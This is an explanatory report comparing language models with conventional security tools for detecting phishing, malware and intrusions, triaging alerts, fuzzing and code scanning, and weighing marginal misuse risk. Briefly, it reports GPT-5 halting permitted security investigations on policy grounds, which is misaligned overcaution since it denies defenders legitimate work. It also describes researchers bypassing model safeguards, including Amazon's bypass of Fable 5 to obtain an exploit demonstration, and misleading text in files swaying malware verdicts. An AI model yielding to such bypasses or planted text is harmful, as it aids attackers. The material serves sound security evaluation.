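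A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. It first turns each item into a row of features. For a network connection, these might be its duration and the number of bytes sent each way; for a program, its size and the Windows functions it calls; for an email, how often it uses each of a thousand words. One common method, gradient-boosted trees, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their results to give a score. The operator sets the score above which the detector raises an alarm, for example so that only one harmless file in a thousand exceeds it.

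Detectors have to meet three demands at once:

- They handle huge volumes. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025.
- They often have to answer within milliseconds, because a file or connection may have to wait for the verdict.
- They must raise very few false alarms, since attacks, like flaws in code, are rare among the items examined.

### Phishing, where most of the evidence is language

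A phishing email has to persuade someone, so its wording contains many clues that it is an attack. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of GPT-4 with classifiers trained on word frequencies. The table shows each detector's accuracy on the original emails and on versions reworded by a language model.

| Detector | Original emails | Reworded emails |
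|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 97.2% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression classifier | 96.8% | 88.6% |

GPT-4 led slightly on the original emails and by more on the reworded ones, probably because rewording changes the words a classifier counts but not the email's request.

In Thapa and colleagues' own test, by contrast, trained classifiers did better than small open models on emails from two old public collections. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters reached 81% accuracy, and a version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion reached 79%. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 49%, no better than a coin toss. But the collections' labels mark spam, while the researchers asked the models about phishing and scams. A model that correctly recognised an unwanted advert as neither would be marked wrong, whereas the classifiers had learned from the labels.

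*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports results on 10,000 web addresses, half of them phishing. Grok 3 Beta did best, with 94% accuracy after seeing six worked examples. That is useful where there is no labelled data to train a classifier, but the model still misclassified about 600 addresses.

Newer models did poorly when they couldn't see the body of the email. Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, gave four systems the sender, the subject line and a few simple facts about each of 1,500 emails, such as the number of spelling errors. Three were general-purpose models: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick. The fourth, Jev 1.13, is a general decision model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev had the highest accuracy, at 79.7%. It caught 725 of the 740 phishing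 emails, but its published scores imply that it flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate ones, or 38%. The facts may have been too thin for any detector to do well, and Malik and colleagues didn't train a classifier on them to check.

### Malware, where models see danger in harmless programs

A language model can't usefully read a program's raw bytes, so researchers first turn the program into text. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026) used Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from a compiled program. On files from 2017, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 80.1% correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 48.1%. An XGBoost model, which uses gradient-boosted trees, reached 98.5% after training on files from the same collection.

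The language models were also tested on an easier set of programs than a real detector would face, because Chawla and Prasad had to leave out many programs that were too long for the models once decompiled. One 187 KB file became 2.5 MB of text. Each model had its own length limit, so the models weren't all tested on the same files.

On malware from 2025, Gemini caught 71 of 120 samples and XGBoost caught 106. It is unclear how many false alarms XGBoost raised. Chawla and Prasad report that its accuracy fell to 74%, but the counts in their table work out to 88%. The two figures agree if one table swapped the number of harmless files XGBoost passed with the number it flagged, which would mean it flagged either 4 or 24 of the 28. These harmless files were all system software chosen for its resemblance to malware.

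*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, on a different kind of text. The text was reports from sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run a program and record what it does. The table compares Gemini with detectors trained on one month of samples. Gemini's figures come from 1,000 reports, half of them on malware, while the detectors' figures are averages over later months of a much larger collection.

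| Detector | What it examines | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | Sandbox report | 96.2% | 8.8% |
| Neurlux, a trained neural network | Sandbox report | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | The file itself | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| The same trees, retrained monthly | The file itself | 95.8% | 0.08% |

Gemini caught slightly more malware than any of the trained detectors, but its false positive rate was 8.8%, nine times Neurlux's and 88 times that of the basic trees. Saul and colleagues consider this rate too high for practical use.

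One of Gemini's false alarms helps explain the rate. It called a harmless program malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the team turned this suspicious behaviour into a rule and ran it on 7,006 harmless programs, the rule matched 158. Gemini recognised what malware tends to do but did not account for how often ordinary software does the same thing. Small models had a similar problem with passwords, where guessing well depends on how common each choice is.

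The trained detectors, however, become less accurate as malware changes. Over a year, the F1 of the gradient-boosted trees fell from about 0.975 to 0.91 as new families of malware appeared. Gemini was more useful here for writing rules. The team had it describe the behaviour of known malware as thousands of rules and discarded any that flagged a harmless training file. These rules, with Gemini judging the unclear cases, held up better over the year than the trees did.

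The samples date from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. To check, Saul and colleagues had a newer version of Gemini write rules from malware first seen in 2026. Those rules caught 93.9% of other samples from that year, almost the same as the 94.2% in the main test. They couldn't repeat the check for false alarms because they had no new harmless files.

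*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) provides the most careful test at low false positive rates, though only with small models. It tested 13 models, none with much more than 8 billion weights, by giving them a text summary of each Windows program and asking whether it was malware. Eleven were decision models like Jev and two were ordinary language models. The main measure was the chance that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5.

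The 13 models scored between 0.40 and 0.86. A simple formula trained on the facts in the summary scored 0.99. In a pilot, each program's build year scored 0.83 on its own, only because the malicious and harmless files came from different collections. Basciano and colleagues removed the year and similar giveaways from the summaries, because a detector could otherwise have scored well just by recognising which collection a file came from.

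The team also set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless files. CLM-8B, a decision model built on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-8B, caught 9% of the malware when asked the single question. The trained formula caught 88%, with a slightly higher false positive rate. The team then trained a simple classifier on the numbers that Qwen3-8B computes internally as it reads the same text, which caught 93%. Those numbers therefore contained most of the evidence needed to detect the malware, even though the direct question missed most of it. Training the classifier took thousands of labelled files, so the result is a specialised tool.

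Because these models read text, false statements in a file can also mislead them. Basciano and colleagues cite an experiment in which falsely describing a program's purpose as legitimate, in a part of the file that never runs, changed 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 verdicts.

### Network traffic, where most of the evidence is numbers

Network connection records contain hardly any language. The UNSW-NB15 collection, which researchers often use to test intrusion detectors, describes each connection with 39 numbers and three categorical fields, such as the protocol. Whether 40 packets in a tenth of a second is normal depends on the network. A classifier can learn what is normal from the collection's 175,341 labelled training records, while a prompted model has to rely on general knowledge.

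In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) rewrote these records as short texts and gave them to small models. With a plain instruction, the models often gave the same answer for every connection. The team then used ordinary code to check the numbers for signs such as a sudden burst of packets and add warning flags. With these flags and fuller instructions, a model with 7 billion weights reached an F1 of about 0.78 on 200 connections, averaged over attacks and harmless traffic.

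A model with 3 billion weights, given solved examples and a tuned threshold, scored about 0.68 on 1,000 connections. If that score is the ordinary F1 for attacks on a balanced set, flagging every connection would have scored 0.67. Results were worse on 2,000 connections. The trained classifiers were faster and more stable.

The flags had also done part of the detection before the model read anything. The models were small, so the study can't show how well a leading model would do, but a larger model would have the same trouble identifying what is normal on a particular network.

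### Judging alerts that a detector has raised

When a detector raises an alert, an analyst has to work out whether it is real. This task suits a language model better than detection does, because there are far fewer items to check, the model can spend minutes on each, and it can look up more evidence. Early models were still poor at it. Sophos' *Benchmarking the Security Capabilities of Large Language Models*, a test from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, found that no model did better than chance at rating the severity of more than 3,300 security incidents on a five-level scale.

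More recent models do far better on the simpler question of whether an alert is real. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark that includes 135 alerts from Snort and Suricata. The model receives each alert with a recording of the network traffic and can run analysis tools before deciding. The table combines results from the benchmark's two sources of traffic.

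| Model | Real attacks recognised, of 55 | False alarms recognised, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms, but it also dismissed three real attacks. That is impressive, but the alerts were probably easier to judge than those a working security team receives. The traffic came from public research collections, at least one of them from 2017, and the researchers had cut it into short recordings.

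SIABench also has a harder part, with 25 incidents and 229 questions about them, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. One incident might require the model to search a copy of a computer's memory, and another to analyse a malicious document. On average, Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 82% of an incident's questions, GPT-5 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B 7%. But Claude answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5.

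Part of the reason is that each incident has about nine questions, and later ones often depend on earlier ones. A model that fails to extract a malicious file from the traffic can't answer later questions about it. Claude correctly answered every question about an attacker's initial scouting, but only a third of those in the hardest memory investigation. GPT-5 also stopped some investigations on policy grounds, and the researchers had to get past its safeguards with a known trick that a security team could hardly rely on.

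### The model that was never sure an alert was false

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave models more limited tools. Each investigation began with a summary of half an hour of a web server's logs and an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The model could pick up to four ready-made database queries, write one of its own, and search other logs for keywords. In further calls, the same model summarised the evidence and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain.

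The researchers ran each model 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period.

| Model | Attack called malicious | Quiet period called benign | Quiet period called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 85 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 52 | 48 |

The tools made a large difference. When the models had only the alert and the summary, none called the attack malicious in any run. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models wrongly called it benign in those runs, but about two-thirds of the verdicts in their table were "uncertain".

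GPT-5-mini scored perfectly on the attack, but all 100 runs examined the same one, in which someone had tried and failed to log in 286 times. The score shows that the model is consistent but doesn't show that it can recognise many kinds of attack. An "uncertain" verdict also leaves the alert for a person to check, and most alerts in practice are false, so GPT-5-mini would save an analyst almost no work. The older Claude 3 Haiku would have cleared 89 of the 100 false alarms.

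Much of this caution may come from the instructions, which were to answer "benign" only when highly confident. GPT-5-mini still distinguished the attack from the quiet period in every run, never calling the attack uncertain or the quiet period malicious. SIABench offered no "uncertain" option, so GPT-5 had to give a definite answer, and it correctly identified every false alarm.

### What security staff use models for

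*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviewees worked in 17 organisations. All had used language models, so they may view the models more favourably than their colleagues do.

They valued models most for work with text. Almost all found them helpful for summarising news about threats, and one team already used a model to write parts of its incident reports. Others used models to write scripts, turn plain-English questions into database queries, or interpret logs from unfamiliar equipment.

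About half could imagine a model detecting attacks in logs by itself, but doubted it was feasible. One objected, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." Another pointed to the millions of log entries the organisation produces each day. Phishing was an exception, as in the tests. One team had built a model-based checker for more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter, and was pleasantly surprised by the results.

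Several interviewees complained that models don't know the organisation they are protecting. One manager's model kept reporting the nightly backups as data theft, because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. A model could learn to recognise backups from a list of scheduled jobs, but many interviewees thought their teams weren't ready to provide that kind of information. They also worried that analysts who came to trust a model would stop noticing the attacks it missed.

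### What it would cost to read every log line

Suppose an organisation produces ten million log lines a day, of 100 tokens each. A model that read them all would process a billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, not counting the model's answers.

Reading only the alerts is much cheaper. Eilertsen and colleagues paid less than $10 for 100 runs of each model they used online, or under 10 cents per investigation. At that price, investigating 1,000 alerts a day would cost less than $100. The saving would disappear at around 10,000 alerts a day, so it depends on a reasonably selective detector.

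The daily bill for reading all ten million lines could also fall to about $38, because Malik and colleagues' figures imply that Jev cost about 4 cents per million tokens. At that price, false alarms would be a bigger obstacle than money. Reading lines one at a time would also miss attacks that show up only as a pattern, such as 286 failed logins, which a simple database query can count almost for free.

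Sending a model only the alerts has a drawback too, because the model can remove false alarms but can't find attacks that the detector missed. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and the model correctly confirms 95% of those, their combined recall is 85.5%.

Saul and colleagues partly avoid this limit by running two different detectors, the gradient-boosted trees and the rules that Gemini wrote, and asking Gemini for a verdict only when they disagree. An attack that one detector misses can still reach Gemini if the other flags it. The combination caught 96.4% of the malware, about as much as Gemini alone in the smaller test, with a false positive rate of 0.03% instead of 8.8%. It still needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more, so a faster detector would have to handle the easy cases first.

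## Do models replace the tools or operate them?

In many of the strongest systems, models operate the tools. The model proposes where a flaw might be or what to try, and a conventional tool searches, measures progress or confirms the result. Anthropic's search for memory errors relied on AddressSanitizer to confirm them, and Claude Code did better on live websites when it had Burp Suite and a browser.

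The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair flaws on their own, produced many designs of this kind. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the entries, describes two ways they produced inputs that trigger a flaw. Some components used a model to improve an ordinary fuzzer, while others had a model write the input directly. Five teams also passed their models' attempts, including the failed ones, to a fuzzer in the hope that small changes would make a near miss work.

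*ATLANTIS* (2025) describes the winning system, from Team Atlanta. In its main engine, the fuzzer and starting files that came with each challenge accounted for 56.8% of the inputs that triggered a flaw. That figure may understate the models' contribution, because each component helped reach new code, and the fuzzer could then search from there.

A later system, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), found 36 of 40 flaws from the competition, compared with Team Atlanta's 29. Its models mark suspicious places in the code, and a fuzzer then tries to trigger a flaw there. The comparison favours the newer system because its developers had already entered an earlier version and knew the challenges. Claude Code, which was not built for this task, found 26.

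### The operator's job

A fuzzer can't test a code library without a driver, a small program that passes each generated input to the library's functions. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zlib, a data compression library. One driver called the compression function correctly but never set the optional file header, so the code that handles headers never ran. Running that code required an extra function call in the driver, which a fuzzer can't add because it changes only the input.

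Lyu and colleagues gave work that engineers normally do to a group of agents, which build the library, prepare starting inputs, write drivers, work out which code the fuzzer failed to reach, and judge whether the library or the driver caused each crash. On 20 libraries, the agents' set-ups reached 45.1% more branches (the alternative paths at each decision in a program) than the existing ones in OSS-Fuzz. The agents reported 128 bugs, of which 102 were real and new. The models cost $3.17 per library, while two earlier systems had needed an average of 8 and 12 hours of manual work to add each library.

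An ordinary fuzzer still ran the inputs, so the agents had taken over the engineer's job, not the fuzzer's. A team that adopted such a system might well fuzz more libraries than before, and so use the fuzzer more. A count of the bugs that "AI found" doesn't show whether a model replaced the fuzzer or ran it.

### Models that write an analyser's rules

CodeQL searches code using queries that each describe a dangerous pattern. These queries are hard to write because the writer must know both security and an unusual programming language. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code write them using the model Sonnet 4.

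The model receives the public description of a known vulnerability and the code changes that fixed it. It writes a query, which CodeQL runs on the project before and after the fix. The query succeeds if it raises an alert involving the changed code in the old version and no such alert in the new one. If it fails, the model gets a report on what went wrong and tries again, up to ten times. For a flaw in how one project read XML files, for example, the query had to name the web request as the source, the XML reader as the sink, and a particular safety setting as the sanitiser.

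This worked for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities in Java projects (53.4%). Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average. The table compares the results with those of CodeQL's standard queries and IRIS, an earlier system that uses a model to pick sources and sinks. It covers the 130 vulnerabilities that all three could be tested on.

| Queries | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's standard queries | 20.0% | 5.5% |
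| IRIS | 35.4% | 3.1% |
| QLCoder | 80.0% | 67.2% |

QLCoder's model was shown a particular flaw and its fix before writing each query, and the researchers then scored the query on that same flaw. The 80% therefore measures how often the model could write a query that detects a flaw it already knew about. CodeQL's standard queries were not tailored to individual flaws in this way, so QLCoder's lead doesn't mean that it is four times as good at finding unknown flaws.

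A fairer test would run the new queries on other projects and count the flaws they find. Wang and colleagues report that one query led them to two previously unknown bugs in two other projects, which is encouraging but only one query out of 94. A team could also keep a query to catch the same flaw if it returns. Either way, CodeQL does the searching, and once the query exists, later scans need no model and give the same result each time.

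### Agents that build a fuzzer's inputs

Some programs reject nearly all random input. A compiler, for example, stops at the first syntax error, so a fuzzer that changes characters at random rarely tests the code beyond the parser. Engineers solve this by writing a generator, a program that produces random but valid inputs. Vikram (*Fuzzing with Agents?*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write generators for seven Java programs and libraries, and compared them with human-written ones.

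On four of the seven, at least one of three versions of the agent reached significantly more branches than the human-written generator. The largest gain, 148%, was on a compression library where the human-written generator produced only random bytes, a weak baseline. On BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, all three versions reached 54% fewer branches than the human-written generator, which used BCEL's own functions to build valid files. The agent could read the code containing those functions but never discovered them, and tried to write the files byte by byte.

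Advanced fuzzers steer later inputs towards unexplored code, but the agents made this part of the fuzzer almost unnecessary. Steering increased the coverage of the human-written generators by 40% on average, and the improvement was significant in all seven cases. For the agents' generators, the average change was between −0.1% and 2.0% and was never significant.

However, the agents had used similar feedback while writing the generators. They could run two-minute fuzzing sessions, look at the results and revise their code, so they had already gained some of the benefit. Vikram also measured coverage rather than flaws found, and tests can run a faulty line millions of times without revealing the fault, as they did in FFmpeg.

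Cost helps explain why the model writes a generator instead of writing the inputs directly. The fastest generators produced about 595 inputs a second, or 6.4 million in a three-hour test. Having a model write that many inputs would cost about $6,400, assuming 100 tokens per input and $10 per million tokens. Each generator cost $7.54 to $12.84 on average, depending on the version of the agent.

### Models that sort alerts or follow fixed steps

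GitHub's security research team first used models to sort alerts from CodeQL, which still did all the searching. GitHub explains that false alarms often follow patterns that are obvious to a person but hard to write as a rule. For instance, a model might recognise that a project checks permissions in an unusual way. According to a summary on daily.dev, this work uncovered about 30 real vulnerabilities.

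The team then removed CodeQL from the process. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a harness that leads a model through a fixed series of tasks. The model divides a project into components and records what each is for and where outside input enters. It then suggests which kinds of flaw each component might have, without checking them. In a new session that excludes the earlier conversation, the model examines each suggestion as if it were an unreliable alert from another tool. It must give the file, the line and a realistic attack before calling something a vulnerability.

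The table shows what happened to the suggestions from 40 projects, most of them web applications with many users.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1,003 |
| Judged to be vulnerabilities by the model | 139 |
| After removing duplicates | 91 |
| Not rejected as false alarms by a person | 71 |
| Serious enough to report | 19 |

When the model checked the suggestions again, it removed most of the poor ones, and 78% of the distinct findings that remained were real. But a person still had to check almost five findings for each one worth reporting. Many of the false alarms depended on things outside the code that a test of the running application could have revealed, such as protections built into web browsers.

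This is closer to replacement than the other arrangements, because the model does the work of both the analyser and the person who sorts its alerts. It suits some flaws much better than others. The model confirmed 38 of its 241 suggestions about access control but none of its 9 about SQL injection. Only three suggestions concerned memory errors, partly because most of the projects used languages that prevent them. GitHub suspects that fuzzers would do better on memory errors and proposes giving the model access to fuzzers. It has since announced on its blog a fuzzing taskflow built on the same framework, in which the model again operates a specialised tool.

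### Does the credit belong to the model or the harness?

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a June 2026 test on one type of flaw, insecure direct object references, like the one on the dental clinic's website. Semgrep ran two models in both its own harness and a more general one. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Model | Semgrep's harness | General coding harness |
|---|---|---|
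| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 28% |

Semgrep's harness added 41 points to GPT-5.5's score and 25 to Opus 4.8's. Changing the model had a much smaller effect. Opus 4.8 led by 8 points in the general harness, and GPT-5.5 led by 8 in Semgrep's. The average difference between the models is therefore zero, which hides the fact that the better model depended on the harness. Because the effect of each depends on the other, the model and the harness can't be given fixed shares of the credit.

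The choice of model also mattered more when the test included a wider range of models. Five other models, run with little more than a prompt, scored from 17% for DeepSeek V4 to 39% for GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM 5.2 scored higher than both models in the table did without Semgrep's harness.

The size of the harness effect is uncertain. Semgrep sells the product that contains the winning harness. It acknowledges that the test covered one task and one dataset in a single run. The 28% may combine results from Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.7, and the post's identification of GPT-5.5's general harness as Codex is only an assumption.

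Semgrep's harness also does some of the searching. It lists the addresses where an application accepts requests, picks out the relevant code and directs the model to it. Part of the credit should therefore go to the harness's conventional program analysis, but Semgrep doesn't report a score for that analysis without a model.

QLCoder provides a second comparison, on 20 vulnerabilities from 2025. Its tools, which let a model look up CodeQL's documentation and check its syntax, raised the success rate of Sonnet 4 from 10% to 35% and that of GPT-5 from 0% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0%, although more of its queries ran. A good harness seems to help a capable model a great deal, but it can't make up for all of a model's weaknesses.

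Some developers attribute their results mostly to the harness. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* reports that one harness reproduced well-known discoveries and found new flaws using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open model GLM 5.1. All three are strong models, so these results don't show that the harness would work with any model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also builds its approach around the harness, but runs it with whichever frontier model is currently best for the task, which suggests that the choice of model still matters.

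### Three models and one shared issue

Even in the same harness, different models can produce very different lists of flaws. In November 2026 the security company Echo announced that it had run Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) carries Echo's press release. After filtering, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Echo sells a service that runs several models on the same code, so it benefits if customers believe that one model isn't enough.

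If all 121 issues were real, dropping one of the three models would lose about 33 of them on average, or more than a quarter. The loss depends on how many real flaws only that model reports, not how many it reports altogether. The same is true of conventional tools, so two finders can score equally without either being able to replace the other. In the Snyk study of 108 flaws, Snyk Code and Claude Code had almost equal scores, yet dropping either would have lost at least 12 flaws.

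Low overlap also suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. If Echo's models each found about the same number of issues, each found about 48, and any two shared about 8. Two independent searches that each found 48 of N issues at random would share about 48²/N, so an overlap of 8 gives a total of nearly 300. This estimate is rough because false findings rarely overlap, which inflates it, and models may all tend to find the same easy flaws, which lowers it.

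Unique findings are valuable only if they are real, since a program that flagged random lines would also share few findings with other tools. Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 31 kept that rating, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work. GLM-5.3, one of the three models tested, wrote the exploits that Echo used to check all the models' findings. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, only those 55 issues were tested this way, so the evidence for the other 66 is weaker.

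Running each model only once per project is a more basic problem. The Claude models' extra findings varied so much between runs for Tal and colleagues that two runs of Mythos might also have produced rather different lists. For example, Mythos was the only model in Echo's study to find one particular flaw. GLM-5.3 missed it because it never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the code but was looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have found the flaw on a second run.

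Other tests show similar disagreement but leave the same question open. *AI Experiment Notes*, from the Japanese government's AI safety institute (Japan AISI), reports that three models found 15, 13 and 13 issues in the same software, and that the lists didn't fully match. The institute has no commercial stake in the result, but it also ran each model only once. The security firm SRLabs found that only two of 53 vulnerability categories appeared in the results of all four models it tested. One of the four had examined only one of the two projects, which limited the possible overlap.

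Running one model several times may give some of the same benefit as using several models. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 known flaws. Combining each model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models. To show that a second model is worth having, Echo would need to compare its new findings with those from a second run of the first model at the same cost.

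### Scoring the tool, the model and the pair

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Here, it needs scores for the tool alone, the model alone, and the two together, all on the same code. Tal and colleagues propose this ablation for future tests of static analysers. Each of the main studies of models that work with tools leaves out at least one of these scores.

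| Study | Tool alone | Model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, with standard queries | No | Yes |
| Vikram | Yes, with human-written generators | No | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes, with existing set-ups | No | Yes |
| Semgrep, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a program has 100 known flaws. The tool alone finds 40 and the model alone finds 55, including 25 of the tool's 40. Dropping the tool would lose 15 flaws, and simply merging the two lists would give 70. The score for the model and tool working together then shows how well the model uses the tool:

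- If the pair finds about 55, the model is ignoring the tool or wrongly dismissing its results.
- If the pair finds about 70, a team could get the same benefit by running the two separately.
- If the pair finds 85, the model is using the tool to reach flaws that neither would find alone.

The model could replace the tool only if it found nearly everything the tool found and adding the tool brought little or no improvement. Researchers therefore need to publish which flaws the model and the tool each found, not only the totals.

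The model-only test must also keep the tool out of the harness. A coding agent with a command line may be able to install and run a fuzzer or an analyser, and its score would then measure the model and tool together. The tool-only test needs a skilled operator. Without one, the combination may look better only because the model set the tool up properly. The operator's hours should be included in the cost.

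The model and tool together should also have no larger a budget than the model alone. If adding the tool doubles the cost, a fair test would compare the pair with two runs of the model.

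## What does a match or a miss say about misuse?

A general-purpose model that falls short of a security tool may still add a lot to what attackers can already do, and one that matches it may add almost nothing. The danger depends on who could already use the tool, what an attacker can do with the model's output, and whether the model can exploit the flaws it finds.

### What a match adds

Marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what attackers can already do, is the difference between two amounts:

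marginal risk = expected harm with the tools and the model − expected harm with the tools alone

If a model found only the flaws that free, simple tools such as Bandit and Semgrep find, at the same cost, an attacker would gain nothing from it. A model that matches these tools' scores adds more risk when it changes something the scores don't measure, such as how much skill an attack requires.

Suppose 1,000 criminals have the expertise to run Burp Suite or ZAP well, and a model gives another 9,000 people the same results. Ten times as many people can then get those results, even though the model does nothing the tools couldn't. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight, and had a complete working exploit in the morning. Those engineers know far more about software than most people,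 so the example doesn't show what a novice could do.

Lower cost can matter even to experts. At the price Lyu and colleagues paid for their agents, preparing 1,000 obscure libraries for fuzzing would cost about $3,200. Earlier systems would have needed at least 8,000 hours of someone's time, so an attacker might never have bothered with those libraries.

A model can also combine jobs that separate tools do. A scanner reports a weakness and a password guesser finds a password, but a person has to decide what to do with each result. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement on single hacking challenges but significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Finally, a model may find flaws that a tool can't, such as missing permission checks, which scanners rarely detect. The model can then add risk even if the two have equal scores.

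### Earlier arguments over scanners and fuzzers

Security specialists argued about a similar tool in 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networks for known weaknesses. Critics warned that it would help novices break in. Administrators could run it too, and network scanners are now routine.

Carlini and colleagues describe similar worries that attackers would use fuzzers to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers still became an important defence, partly because projects such as OSS-Fuzz put significant resources into running them on open-source code. The benefit to defenders therefore depended on someone paying for that work.

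These precedents are reassuring about models that only find flaws, but less so about models that write exploits. SATAN listed weaknesses that were already public, and a fuzzer produces an input that crashes a program. With either tool, a person still had to write any exploit, and even an expert may not be able to turn a crash into an attack.

### Which tools and models count as already available?

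Any estimate of marginal risk depends on what counts as already available, which changes over time. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in 2021 in a widely used Java library. A model that found the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today adds nothing because scanners and existing models can already do so.

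This kind of reasoning played a part in a dispute in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

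Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also found the flaws that Fable 5 had identified, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, so it is unclear how much the comparison influenced the decision.

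The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Someone else might have got more out of Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to the model, but it had a strong commercial interest in the answer. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, but that doesn't show whether weaker models could do the same work.

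Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a draft framework for scoring such bypasses. One of its four criteria is how much more a user can do with the bypass than with existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

Counting other AI models as existing tools can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model raises the success rate of some kind of attack by 2 percentage points over the previous one, the rate will have risen by 20 points after ten releases. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could approve all ten without judging the total increase.

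Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, partly guards against this. It defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, but it also commits the company to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If the marginal argument is a major part of the case for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. For one threshold on biological and chemical weapons, the policy suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A similar fixed date for cyberattacks would keep the baseline from rising with each small step.

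### Why a miss doesn't show that a model is safe

When a model does worse than a tool, the test may have understated what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But if a developer can omit these techniques when testing its own models, outside testers with smaller budgets probably omit them more often.

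A model that fails every time in one harness can sometimes succeed in another. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. In the standard harness, only Mythos Preview gained full control of the program. Another model did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary harness.

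A few test runs can also miss a rare success. If a model completes an attack on 3% of attempts, an evaluator who runs it ten times will probably see only failures, while an attacker who runs it 100 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

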